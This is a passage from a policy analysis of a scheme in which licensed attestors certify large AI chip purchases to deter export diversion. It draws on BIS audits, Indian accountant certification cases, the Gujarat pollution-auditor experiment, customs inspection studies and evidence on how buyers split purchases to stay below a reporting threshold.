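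BIS accepted both recommendations but objected to the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that these checks are only one part of its work. The inspector general replied that the checks are BIS's primary way of verifying that nobody has diverted the goods. The audit covers all exports, and BIS had the descriptions of the unchecked goods redacted, so the audit provides no failure rate for AI chips.

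Choosing what to check is also a weak point. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), on exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, describes specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand and tracking the results in spreadsheets. Most of those interviewed did not mention using BIS's guidelines on which shipments to target, and one did not know them. One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 38 found signs of a violation, and officers could not complete 94, for reasons such as a locked door or a company they couldn't find. These rates would not apply to exports as a whole, because BIS was looking for risky shipments.

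Certificates could help target inspections. If every purchase came with the model, quantity, serial numbers and declared site in a standard form, software could pick sites to inspect and flag two buyers who claimed the same building. But BIS would still have to follow up on private inspectors' reports, and a report of missing chips would do little good if it stayed unread for a year. For each million chips, inspectors would send BIS about 840 reports a year, more than six times the number of checks it has been selecting in China and Hong Kong. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

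### Checking location without a visit

Chips can also help show where they are. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away. A signed reply after 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and probably much nearer, because signals in cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A slow reply proves less, since a busy network also causes delay.

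Avellar regards this as a relatively cheap source of almost immediate information, since some chips can already sign messages. It provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they are usually switched off. A smuggled chip that is disconnected from the internet won't respond either. She suggests using the timing checks first, then sending an inspector or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. That would suit Grunewald's auditors, who could make fewer visits to chips that respond every day and more to those that have stopped responding.

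American law does not yet require any of this. Alvarez & Marsal reported in July 2026 that the Chip Security Act, the bill on location tracking, had passed committee in Congress. In early December it was still pending as part of the annual defence bill.

Alvarez & Marsal considers a rule about location necessary but insufficient. The firm has a commercial interest in that view, but a chip in a Malaysian data centre can indeed pass a location check every day while a Chinese company trains a model on it over the internet. To detect this, someone would have to check who the data centre's customers are, and keep checking as they change.

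## Why the scheme depends on a licensed profession

The third premise is that competent attestors exist and report truthfully. A smuggler who sets up one front company to buy 10,000 H100s could set up another to certify the purchase, and a bank clerk could not tell that company from a real inspection firm. The simplest protection is to accept certificates only from licensed attestors. Licensing also gives the authority some assurance that the signer is skilled and a way to punish careless work.

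### What a licence adds to a signature

To get a licence, an accountant must usually pass exams and work under supervision. This shows a minimum of skill in the subjects examined, which do not include chips. The accountant's name then goes on a register that the bank can check. Professional standards set out how much work an accountant must do before signing, so signing without looking is a breach even if the certificate turns out to be right. A disciplinary body hears complaints and can suspend or expel members, so an accountant who signs a false certificate risks more than an unlicensed consultant, who might lose only one client.

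The threat of losing a licence is a weaker deterrent when the order is large. If a licence adds $50,000 a year to an accountant's earnings for the next 20 years, it is worth $1 million. If a false certificate has a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected loss from signing one is $100,000. At the resale prices reported for smuggled chips, diverting the $300 million example order could bring in an extra $150 million to $300 million. The smuggler could offer the accountant $1 million, ten times the expected loss, for less than 1% of that extra revenue. The earnings and the 10% are invented, but the gap is so wide that other plausible figures would leave the same problem.

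A licence is better protection against carelessness and small favours than against a large bribe. A firm with thousands of clients has more to lose than one accountant, which is a reason to license firms as well as individuals. An authority could also require two unconnected attestors for the largest orders, so that a smuggler would have to bribe both.

### A number that shows the certificate is real

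A register helps only if the person named on it really signed the certificate. To verify this, India uses a Unique Document Identification Number (UDIN), which an accountant generates on the website of ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute. The institute made the number compulsory for certificates in February 2019, after people had been signing documents while posing as chartered accountants. A forger can copy a signature and a rubber stamp, but would need access to a real accountant's login to generate a valid number.

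The Income Tax Department lists the authenticity of certificates among the problems with its old form for payments abroad. The new Form 146 has a field for the UDIN, which the department can check with ICAI in real time. It also has fields for the accountant's tax number and the firm's registration number, so that the department can compare them with its own database.

An accountant can file Form 146 without a UDIN by ticking a box to promise to add one later. In a compute scheme, the same option could let the bank send the money before anyone had confirmed that the certificate was real, so the bank should have to wait for a valid UDIN.

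A valid number shows that a registered accountant issued the certificate, but not that the accountant did any work or that the facts are true. It could still help an authority find careless signers, because each number identifies one accountant. Software could flag an accountant who certified hundreds of payments for the same two clients within a few months.

### The Madras High Court on forged documents

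In *Murali Krishna Chakrala Vs. The Deputy Director* (2022), the Madras High Court considered how much checking an Indian accountant must do before signing. The case concerned B.K. Electro Tool Products, a supposed importer registered in the name of a man who had no means to run a business. According to the Enforcement Directorate, India's agency for financial crime, the people behind the company opened accounts at seven banks and used forged import papers to send about $8.2 million abroad.

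Murali Krishna Chakrala, a chartered accountant, had issued five certificates for the company on Form 15CB, the predecessor of Form 146. A man whose sales tax returns he had once handled asked for them and supplied the documents. The certificates stated, correctly, that payments for imports did not need Form 15CB. The company then presented them to one of the banks to support transfers of 34.5 million rupees (about $500,000) to Hong Kong. Chakrala said he charged 800 to 1,000 rupees (about $12 to $15) for each certificate and kept no record of the ones he issued.

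The Enforcement Directorate prosecuted Chakrala along with the alleged organisers, objecting that he had never looked into the finances of the company's supposed owner or spoken to the owner. The High Court threw out the case against him. It concluded from the wording of the form that an accountant has to "only examine the nature of the remittance and nothing more", and does not have to find out whether the client's documents are genuine. The judges compared him to a lawyer who advises a bank on title deeds but cannot know whether they are real.

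The ruling was about criminal liability, and the judges tied it to the facts of the case. Chakrala had earned very little from the certificates, and he had helped investigators identify the client who the judges said was behind the operation. An accountant who knew the papers were forged could not safely rely on the ruling.

The Enforcement Directorate took the case to the Supreme Court of India, which dismissed its petition on 18 March 2024, according to Taxscan's *Supreme Court Protects CAs*. In the order, as quoted in ABCAUS's *Chartered Accountant issuing Form 15CB not required check genuineness or otherwise* (2025), the judges say only that they found no reason to interfere. The dismissal leaves the High Court's decision in force, but an order without reasons does not turn the High Court's reasoning into a Supreme Court precedent. *Supreme Court Protects CAs* therefore slightly overstates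 the dismissal by presenting it as confirmation of the High Court's view.

A second Supreme Court order, from November 2025, is even weaker support for the ruling, although TaxGuru's *K. Murali Krishna Vs Deputy Director* treats it as another endorsement. The order refers to a Madras decision of 8 August 2024, almost two years after the one that freed Chakrala. It also dismisses the accountant's own application, which would be unlikely if the court were upholding a decision in his favour.

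### From criminal law to professional discipline

A court might refuse to jail a careless accountant and still expect the profession to discipline them. In ICAI's *Deputy Director of Income Tax (Inv.) vs. CA. Sharmi Sudha M G* (2025), the profession's disciplinary committee took much the same view as the High Court.

Sharmi Sudha signed 470 certificates for two travel companies in about ten months, or around two every working day. The payments averaged $50,000 each, and the companies described them as advances to foreign tour operators. She saw invoices, passenger lists with passport details, and the companies' declarations that they were following the foreign exchange rules. There was no written contract. She asked for the passengers' phone numbers, but signed even though the client refused to provide them, citing confidentiality.

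ICAI's director of discipline formed a preliminary view that the accountant had failed to exercise due diligence. He noted that the invoices came without air tickets or hotel bills and that she had been suspicious. The committee at first agreed, but in November 2025 it found her not guilty. It held that the certificate gives no assurance that the transaction is genuine or that anyone provided the services, and added that banks sometimes ask for a separate certificate to cover the services.

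The committee also thought it impractical to check every travel document unless there was reason for suspicion. Sharmi Sudha had some reason, because the client would not let her contact any of the travellers. In an assurance engagement, she would probably have had to investigate further. The committee's decision makes more sense if the certificate covers only tax, because no Indian tax would have been due on the payments as the invoices described them.

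The case took more than five and a half years from complaint to decision. The tax investigators who filed the complaint attended none of the four hearings. They had filed a similar complaint against another accountant, in ICAI's *Deputy Director of Income Tax (Inv.) vs. CA. Arul Anto Magesh A* (2025). Three of the five committee members who cleared Sharmi Sudha were accountants, and the government had nominated the other two. An accountant deciding how carefully to read a client's papers would have little reason to fear a swift penalty, though none of this proves that the decision was wrong.

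The threat was greater before the Madras ruling. Justice Kanneganti's *Criminal Petition No.9701 of 2021* (2021), a bail order from the Telangana High Court, concerned an accountant who had spent more than a month in jail. Prosecutors alleged that he had knowingly sold certificates to shell companies for 1,000 to 1,500 rupees each, as part of a 17-billion-rupee fraud. The judge ruled only on bail, so these remained allegations.

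### What a certificate is worth under that duty

An Indian front company could order the 10,000 H100s and show its accountant a forged lease for a data centre in Chennai. If the compute certificate carried the same duty as Form 15CB, the accountant could sign it without checking the lease with the landlord. The certificate would correctly describe the payment as a purchase of chips, but it would give an export authority no reliable information about where the chips were going.

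Such a certificate would still put a named professional and a set of documents on record, which can help a later investigation. Chakrala's certificates led investigators to him, he led them to his client, and the client led them to another suspect. But Chakrala gave his statement in January 2022, more than five years after he had uploaded the certificates. In that time, diverted chips could have trained several generations of models and reached the end of their useful lives.

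A bank manager and the customs service stopped the fraud. The manager, who worked at a different bank from the one that received the certificates, became suspicious of some import documents and sent them to customs. Officials there found that most were forged, including those of B.K. Electro Tool Products. Customs could compare the documents with its own records, whereas the accountant had only what his client had given him.

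The High Court based its reading on the text of Form 15CB, so a compute rule with different text could impose a stricter duty. The rule could require the accountant to confirm the order with the seller, contact the data centre's owner, look up the buyer's ownership in an official register and refuse to sign if the client withheld information needed for these checks. An accountant bound by that last requirement could not have accepted confidentiality as a reason for withholding the information.

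Nobody will do this work for $15. If it took 40 hours at $300 an hour, the fee would be $12,000, or 0.004% of the price of the example order. It would also be reasonable to protect an accountant who missed a clever forgery despite carrying out every listed check and having no cause for suspicion. Without that protection, careful accountants might refuse the work and leave it to less careful ones. Smugglers can read a fixed list of checks too, so the rule would also need a general duty to follow up anything suspicious.

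### Who could recognise a training cluster

Members of professions other than accounting could also issue the certificates, but their licences work differently. Some of the people who know most about AI hardware have no licence that could be revoked.

| | Accountants | Testing and inspection firms | Engineers | AI auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Exams and supervised practice | Outside assessment of the firm's staff, methods and equipment | Exams and experience, if the law requires a licence | No common test |
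| Register | Professional body or state | List of accredited firms | Licensed engineers only | No established one |
| Duty of care | Professional standards and the wording of the certificate | Test method and contract | Professional codes and local law | Mostly the contract |
| Discipline | Suspension or expulsion | Loss of accreditation | Suspension or loss of licence | No common body |
| What they risk | A career | The firm's business in that field | A licence, though many can work without one | Reputation and clients |
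| Can they recognise a training cluster? | Rarely without help | They can test chips and count servers | Yes, with data-centre experience | Often from training records, less often from hardware |

An order for 10,000 H100s might appear on an invoice as 1,250 servers, along with switches and several thousand cables. An accountant can check that the quantities and prices match the contract, and would be better than an engineer at noticing that the money came from an unrelated company or that the buyer's directors had changed the week before. An engineer with data centre experience could tell whether the building had enough power and cooling, and would notice if the buyer declared that the servers would run an online shop but ordered networking equipment that made sense only for training a large model.

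The strongest certificate would be signed by both an accountant and an engineer or inspection firm. The accountant could sign for the buyer's identity, ownership and payment, and the engineer or firm for the equipment and the site. A disciplinary body would then know whom to hold responsible for each fact. Assurance standards also allow the accountant to sign alone. Responsibility would still be clear, but accountants might charge more or avoid the work because they would be blamed for an engineer's mistakes.

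### An AI-auditing profession in late 2026

AI auditors know most about what happens after the chips arrive, but their profession is still forming. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI companies, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Where no single organisation has all the skills, they suggest subcontracting or consortia. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American regulator of company auditors. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

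That would supply most of what the last column of the table lacks. The auditors would look at a developer's safety and security practices, and the proposal also gives them access to information about how the company allocates its compute. They could then compare the chips in use with those certified when the developer bought them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or certify products, so they may have an interest in a larger market for such work.

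Legislators have also taken up AI audits. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required people who audit certain AI systems to enrol with a state agency. This would have created a public register, though enrolment is a weaker requirement than passing an exam. California's SB 813, also introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers with a certificate some protection against lawsuits. Illinois has addressed AI audits in SB 315. None of the three measures is known to license anyone to certify chip purchases.

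The export auditors Grunewald proposes would come closest to the licensed profession this scheme needs, but they would start work only after delivery. The laboratories that test H200s are the closest existing example of an approved attestor for AI chips, but they do not check the buyer.

### Shortages, prices and borders

Finding enough accountants should not be difficult. At 40 hours each, checking a thousand compute purchases a year would take 40,000 hours, or about 25 people working 1,600 hours a year. Engineers who understand large clusters are more likely to be scarce, because AI companies compete for the same people. A scheme could need less of their time if accountants handled the paperwork and engineers checked only the equipment and the site.

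Restricting a service to licence holders can raise its price. The certificates in the Indian cases were so cheap that hasty work was the greater danger. A small group of specialists approved for AI compute might well charge much more, but even $120,000, ten times the $12,000 estimated above, would be only 0.04% of the price of 10,000 chips. For a university buying 100 chips for $3 million, the same fee would be 4% of the price, which is a reason to set the threshold high or to offer a shorter check for small orders.

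If a shortage of approved attestors delayed a large shipment, the buyer would lose far more than the $12,000 fee. At the assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, 10,000 H100s can earn $4.2 million in a week, so a week's delay would cost their buyer 350 times the fee. An authority should therefore approve enough attestors to prevent queues, and could let a buyer apply to a public inspector if no private one was available within a few days.

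Certificates from abroad are harder to rely on. A Malaysian buyer might give an American seller a certificate from a Malaysian accountant. A system like the UDIN would let the seller confirm that the accountant was real, but the seller would still have to trust Malaysia's exams, standards and discipline. The H200 rule avoids this problem by accepting only laboratories headquartered in the United States. That is practical for testing chips in the country, but American accountants may not know how to read a Malaysian company's records or have the right to see them.

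Governments could agree to recognise each other's attestors if each could inspect the work of the other's attestors, but such agreements can take a long time. For more than a decade, China did not give American regulators full access to the Chinese accounting firms that audited companies listed in New York. It allowed complete inspections only in 2022, after Congress had passed a law that could have removed those companies from American exchanges. The United States had unusual leverage because the companies wanted American investors. It would have less leverage over a certificate for chips that a Chinese company had bought from a Chinese manufacturer.

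In countries where the accounting profession is not independent of the government, the power to revoke licences can make certificates less reliable, because accountants may lose their licences for reporting facts the government dislikes. This is the main difficulty for a treaty between rival states. India's system does not need to solve this problem, because the Indian government relies on Indian accountants to protect its own tax revenue.

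### Public inspectors

An authority could instead employ the attestors itself, much as India lets a tax official issue the certificate in place of an accountant. Public inspectors do not need to win clients, and a government may trust them with sensitive details such as a data centre's location and security.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI. They include the certification of aircraft, radio devices and medical software, the auditing of company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each, the paper examines who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

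Public bodies were more involved when the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to check, the risks were uncertain and a failure could badly hurt outsiders. They also tended to be more involved in markets with only a few companies. In aviation, public bodies play a large role in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises the auditors.

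For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle much of the rest, including audits of a company's governance and security. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing, but caution that this is a rough first approximation.

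The study's criteria suggest a way to divide the work, although it does not cover chip purchases. Checking an invoice is routine and costs little, which favours private accountants. An order for 10,000 chips involves a secret site, a concentrated market and possible harm to people outside the deal, all of which favour public inspectors. India's rule would allow much the same split, with public staff taking the largest orders. The 25 people needed for a thousand purchases would make a small public office. If a lower threshold brought in 10,000 purchases a year, the authority would need about 250 people and would have more reason to use private firms.

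These findings are weaker evidence than they may appear. Nearly all the cases are American, and the study did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. It assumed instead that regimes work better when their auditors suit the conditions in the industry. The pattern it found might also reflect political history or the budgets agencies happened to get.

Public inspectors can also fail, as BIS's backlog of overdue checks shows. If an inspection office with that record had to approve shipments in advance, honest buyers would wait for months, and its staff would face intense pressure to approve orders without proper checks. A public office would therefore need deadlines, enough staff to meet them, and outside review of its work.

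## Whether attestors paid by the buyer report truthfully

A licensed attestor who knows the subject may still have a reason to sign a false certificate. If the buyer chooses the attestor and pays the fee, the attestor's income depends on the company it is supposed to check. The buyer wants a clean certificate, and if the attestor refuses to sign one, the buyer can hire another attestor for this purchase and later ones.

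This conflict of interest can arise without a bribe. In the earlier example, an accountant with a licence worth $1 million and a 10% chance of discovery faced an expected loss of $100,000 from one false certificate. Suppose a client buys chips ten times a year and pays $12,000 for each certificate, half of which is profit. An accountant who loses the client by refusing one signature gives up $60,000 a year, which adds up to more than the expected loss within two years. A reputation for leniency might also attract other buyers. The H200 rule bars the laboratory from owning a stake in the deal, but the exporter still chooses the laboratory.

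Researchers can't easily tell how often attestors give in to the buyers who pay them, because a false certificate looks just like a true one. To find out, they need a second, independent measurement of the same facts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there had had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

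The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The Indian accountant who charged $12 to $15 for a certificate was working in a similar market.

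The sample consisted of all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to the audit rule. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary market. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
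- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

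Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the ordinary market, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results.

### False readings just under the limit

The pattern was clearest for the dust in boiler fumes. In the ordinary market, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, they found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been aiming for a level just below the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

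The auditors also reported figures just below the limit for some very clean plants, apparently because writing down such a figure cost less than measuring the true one.

| | Ordinary market | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

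The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the reformed plants. This suggests that the improvement was not due only to better auditors joining the scheme, although the evidence is weaker when the researchers compare each firm's readings with the colleges' readings.

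About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a reading slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was over ten times the limit. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary market. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

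The reform made audit reports more accurate but did little to increase the share of plants that submitted one. In the second year, 70% of the plants under the reform submitted an audit, compared with 64% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the plants that did not submit one had closed or changed their products, but others chose to risk a penalty. A similar reform in a compute scheme would also do little to increase the number of reports submitted.

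### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so the 80% reduction is their combined effect. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the parts probably depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but did not expect to be checked could keep the money without doing the work. Checks alone would be a weak deterrent if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

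The researchers have some evidence that accuracy pay helped. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. However, every reformed plant moved to accuracy pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

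Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat checks mattered. Auditors who had recently had a client rechecked in the ordinary market became more accurate there, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. Extra income alone probably does not explain the improvement, because firms working under both systems could spend the extra money on either group of plants. The experiment did not isolate the effect of random assignment. An authority that adopted only the cheapest part of the reform therefore could not expect an 80% reduction.

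Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

### Governments that hired inspectors for their imports

Customs programmes provide evidence from many more countries, though not from randomised experiments. In 1985 Indonesia hired a Swiss company, SGS, to inspect goods before they left the exporting country. By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried such pre-shipment inspection. The inspectors examined a shipment at the exporter's premises or the port, assessed its quantity, value and tariff category, and reported to the importing country's government. The government could then compare their report with the importer's declaration. The fee was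 usually about 1% of the goods' value. In most programmes the government paid it, so the inspectors had less reason to please the importer.

In *Integrity for Hire*, Yang (2008) studied import duties in 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000. For 19 of them, he had data from before and after inspections began. He looked at how each country's revenue changed, allowing for its existing trend and for worldwide changes from year to year. Comparing countries with and without inspections would have been misleading, because poorer countries with more corrupt officials were more likely to hire inspectors.

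Revenue from duties rose by 15–30% in the first five years of a programme. Other tax revenues did not rise noticeably, so a general economic boom or tax reform is an unlikely explanation. The result also held within periods when a country had the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs. Yang found signs that importers had become more honest. Over the same five years, the value of imports that customs recorded rose by about 7% relative to the exports that trading partners recorded, and importers seemed to put fewer goods in the wrong tariff category.

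On his most cautious estimate, inspections cost 90 cents for every $100 of imports and brought in $2.29 of extra duty. Duties seemed to rise further in later years, but he is less confident that inspections caused this, because other taxes had begun to rise too.

Hiring inspectors can reduce fraud on average but fail in some countries. In *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga (2006) modeled importers and customs officers who might collude, and found that hiring inspectors could either increase or reduce fraud. In their data, after inspections began, importers understated the value of their goods more in Argentina and Indonesia but less in the Philippines. All three countries are among the 19 in Yang's study.

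Even in the Philippines, duty avoidance may not have fallen overall. Yang cites his own separate study, which found that importers there moved many goods into categories the inspectors did not cover.

The differences arose partly because the inspectors usually could not act on what they found. Customs officers still collected the duty, and a corrupt officer could ignore an accurate report unless someone more senior compared it with the duty collected. Some governments may have hired inspectors mainly because international lenders wanted them to. *Committing to Civil Service Reform*, another study of these programmes, argues that inspection works best where the customs service already performs fairly well, because it makes evaders easier to catch. In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped reduce customs fraud, but that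 corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

An export authority with a backlog like BIS's could waste good certificates in the same way. None of the customs studies shows whether it matters who pays the inspector, since Yang does not compare the programmes that governments paid for with the few that importers paid for. The main evidence for changing who pays comes from Gujarat.

### An unproven case in software

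A dispute over the software company Delve involves a similar conflict of interest. Delve helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects data, and certificates under the security standard ISO 27001. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending its customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies this, arguing that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly fabricated documents were standard templates.

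Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that Delve's founders blame the allegations on a malicious actor who they say stole and misrepresented company data. The founders also apologised for falling short of their own standards and offered customers free new audits. The allegations remain unproven, so they are not evidence that false certificates are common in technology.

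The referral arrangement would be a risk in a compute scheme even if every allegation against Delve were false. An auditor could lose most of its business by upsetting a company that refers hundreds of clients to it, whereas upsetting one small client would lose it only one fee. A server seller or broker that helped many buyers with their paperwork could have the same influence over attestors. Changing how buyers choose their attestors would achieve little if sellers and brokers kept that influence.

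### What can be checked twice

A chip count is in some ways easier to check than pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different results ten days apart. If an attestor counts 10,000 installed H100s and records their serial numbers, a second inspector should find the same chips. A mismatch would mean that the first count was wrong or that somebody had moved chips since. It is easier to tell which if the second visit comes soon after the first.

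A certificate issued before payment is harder to recheck, because the chips may not exist yet. The second attestor can check only the contract, the buyer's ownership and the plans for the site. If both attestors see the same forged lease, they may well make the same mistake. The second attestor should therefore rely on sources that the buyer does not control.

Nobody can recheck the buyer's purpose. Two honest attestors would record the same stated purpose, but their agreement would not show that it was true. The certificate should therefore list the stated purpose separately, as recorded but not verified.

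The Gujarat reform also involved much smaller sums. It worked against auditors who saved a few hundred dollars by skipping measurements, but it would probably do much less against a smuggler who could afford a million-dollar bribe.

### Rules for a compute certificate, and what they would cost

**The authority should assign the attestor.** Suppose 5% of attestors would sign anything for money. A smuggler who is free to choose needs to find only one of them. Random assignment would give the smuggler a 5% chance of getting a corrupt attestor, or a 0.25% chance of getting two if the order needed two. But if the order needed only one and the smuggler could cancel and reapply through new front companies, 14 attempts would give better than even odds of drawing a corrupt attestor. When the authority recognises a repeat application for a similar order, it should therefore send it back to the first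 attestor. It should also look into buyers who keep withdrawing.

The main drawback is that a new attestor has to learn the buyer's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where that takes a lot of work. Buyers also need a way to object if, for example, the attestor works for a competitor, but a buyer with unlimited objections could keep rejecting attestors until it got the one it wanted.

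**Buyers should pay into a common pool.** The pool would pay the attestor the same fee whether or not it signed the certificate. A thousand certificates a year at $12,000 each would cost $12 million, but if buyers would otherwise pay attestors directly, the only extra cost is running the pool. The fee should reflect the work involved rather than the value of the order. The 1% that customs inspectors charged would come to $3 million on the 10,000-chip order, 250 times the estimated cost of the certificate.

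**A second attestor should repeat some of the checks.** Rechecking a random 20% of a thousand certificates would cost about $2.4 million a year if each recheck cost as much as the original. If rechecks always exposed a false certificate, the chance of catching an attestor who had signed k of them would be:

1 − 0.8^k

An attestor who routinely signed without looking would have an 89% chance of being caught over ten false certificates. But a smuggler might need only one, which would carry a 20% chance of being caught, and the recheck might come after the chips had gone. The authority should therefore recheck every very large order before releasing the money or the chips. The fee would be trivial for such an order, but each day of delay could cost the buyer of 10,000 H100s up to $600,000 in lost rental income, so the two attestors should work at the same time.

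**Accuracy should affect the attestor's pay.** With the same proportions as in Gujarat, a $12,000 average fee would become $14,000 for the most accurate half, about $10,700 for the next quarter and $9,300 for the rest, leaving the average unchanged. If nearly all certificates were correct, however, a ranking would mostly reward luck, and it would be fairer to cut the fee only when a recheck found an error that the attestor should have caught. Either method could lead attestors to neglect anything the second attestor was unlikely to check, so the authority should vary what it rechecks.

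**The authority must act on the results.** Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they had reason to fear the regulator, and customs inspections had less effect where officials could ignore the reports. A compute authority would need staff to investigate each mismatch, a deadline for each investigation, and the power to suspend the attestor and stop the buyer's next order. Enforcement could easily cost more than the rechecks, because a contested suspension may take lawyers and investigators months.

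## Splitting a purchase to stay below the threshold

The fourth premise is that buyers cannot cheaply escape, for example by splitting a large purchase into pieces below the threshold.

Suppose a rule requires a certificate for purchases of $10 million or more, and a developer wants $500 million of H100s, or about 16,700 chips. The developer could place an order for just under $10 million every week for almost a year. It could place all the orders in one week with different sellers, so that no seller sees the total. Or it could set up dozens of companies and have each of them buy once. If the authority adds up each buyer's purchases over a year, it will notice the weekly orders. It also needs records from every seller to notice the simultaneous ones. It will miss the purchases by dozens of companies unless it discovers that the companies have the same owner.

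### How many pieces, and the chance of a check

The developer needs at least 51 orders to keep each one below $10 million, because 50 equal orders would each reach the threshold exactly. If the threshold were $100 million, six orders would be enough. Now suppose that nobody adds the orders together, but that examiners check a random 2% of small purchases. The chance that they check at least one of n orders is:

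1 − 0.98^n

That gives 64% for 51 orders and 11% for six. A lower threshold makes splitting riskier because the buyer needs more orders, and each one gives an examiner another chance to notice something.

However, an examiner who picks one of the 51 orders sees only about 330 chips going to a small company, which may look ordinary. The authority cares about the chance that checking one order exposes the whole purchase.

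| How often a check on one order leads to the rest | 51 orders below $10 million | 6 orders below $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 64% | 11% |
| Half the time | 40% | 6% |
| One time in ten | 10% | 1% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the buyer loses very little by splitting its purchase. With either threshold, examiners would check an average of $10 million of the $500 million. If they stopped every order they checked, the buyer would still receive 98% of its chips.

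The 2% chance of a check is also an average. If examiners choose purchases that look suspicious, 51 ordinary-looking orders might each have a 0.5% chance of a check, which lowers the chance of at least one check from 64% to 23%. If examiners choose buyers instead, a developer that places all 51 orders in its own name has only a 2% chance of a check, but the examiner would then see every order. Splitting the orders among 51 companies brings the chance of at least one check back to 64%, but each check reveals much less.

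### What happened at other thresholds

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add up a day's transactions if they know these were made by or for the same person. Since 1986 it has been a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal and the person uses several banks. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person split the transactions to avoid the report.

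A compute authority could use a similar offence against a buyer whose emails discuss how to stay below the threshold. Without such evidence, the buyer's purpose is hard to prove, because a young company may well buy chips in batches as it raises money. The American law has also affected many people who had no other crime to hide. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. It would be fairer to require a certificate for related purchases automatically, and to prosecute only with proof of intent.

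Public purchasing provides evidence of how people behave near a threshold. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values. Contracts then bunched just below those values, and the manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in the probability that a contract went to a firm with anonymous owners. Officials may have split some contracts and underestimated the value of others, but the bunching would look the same either way.

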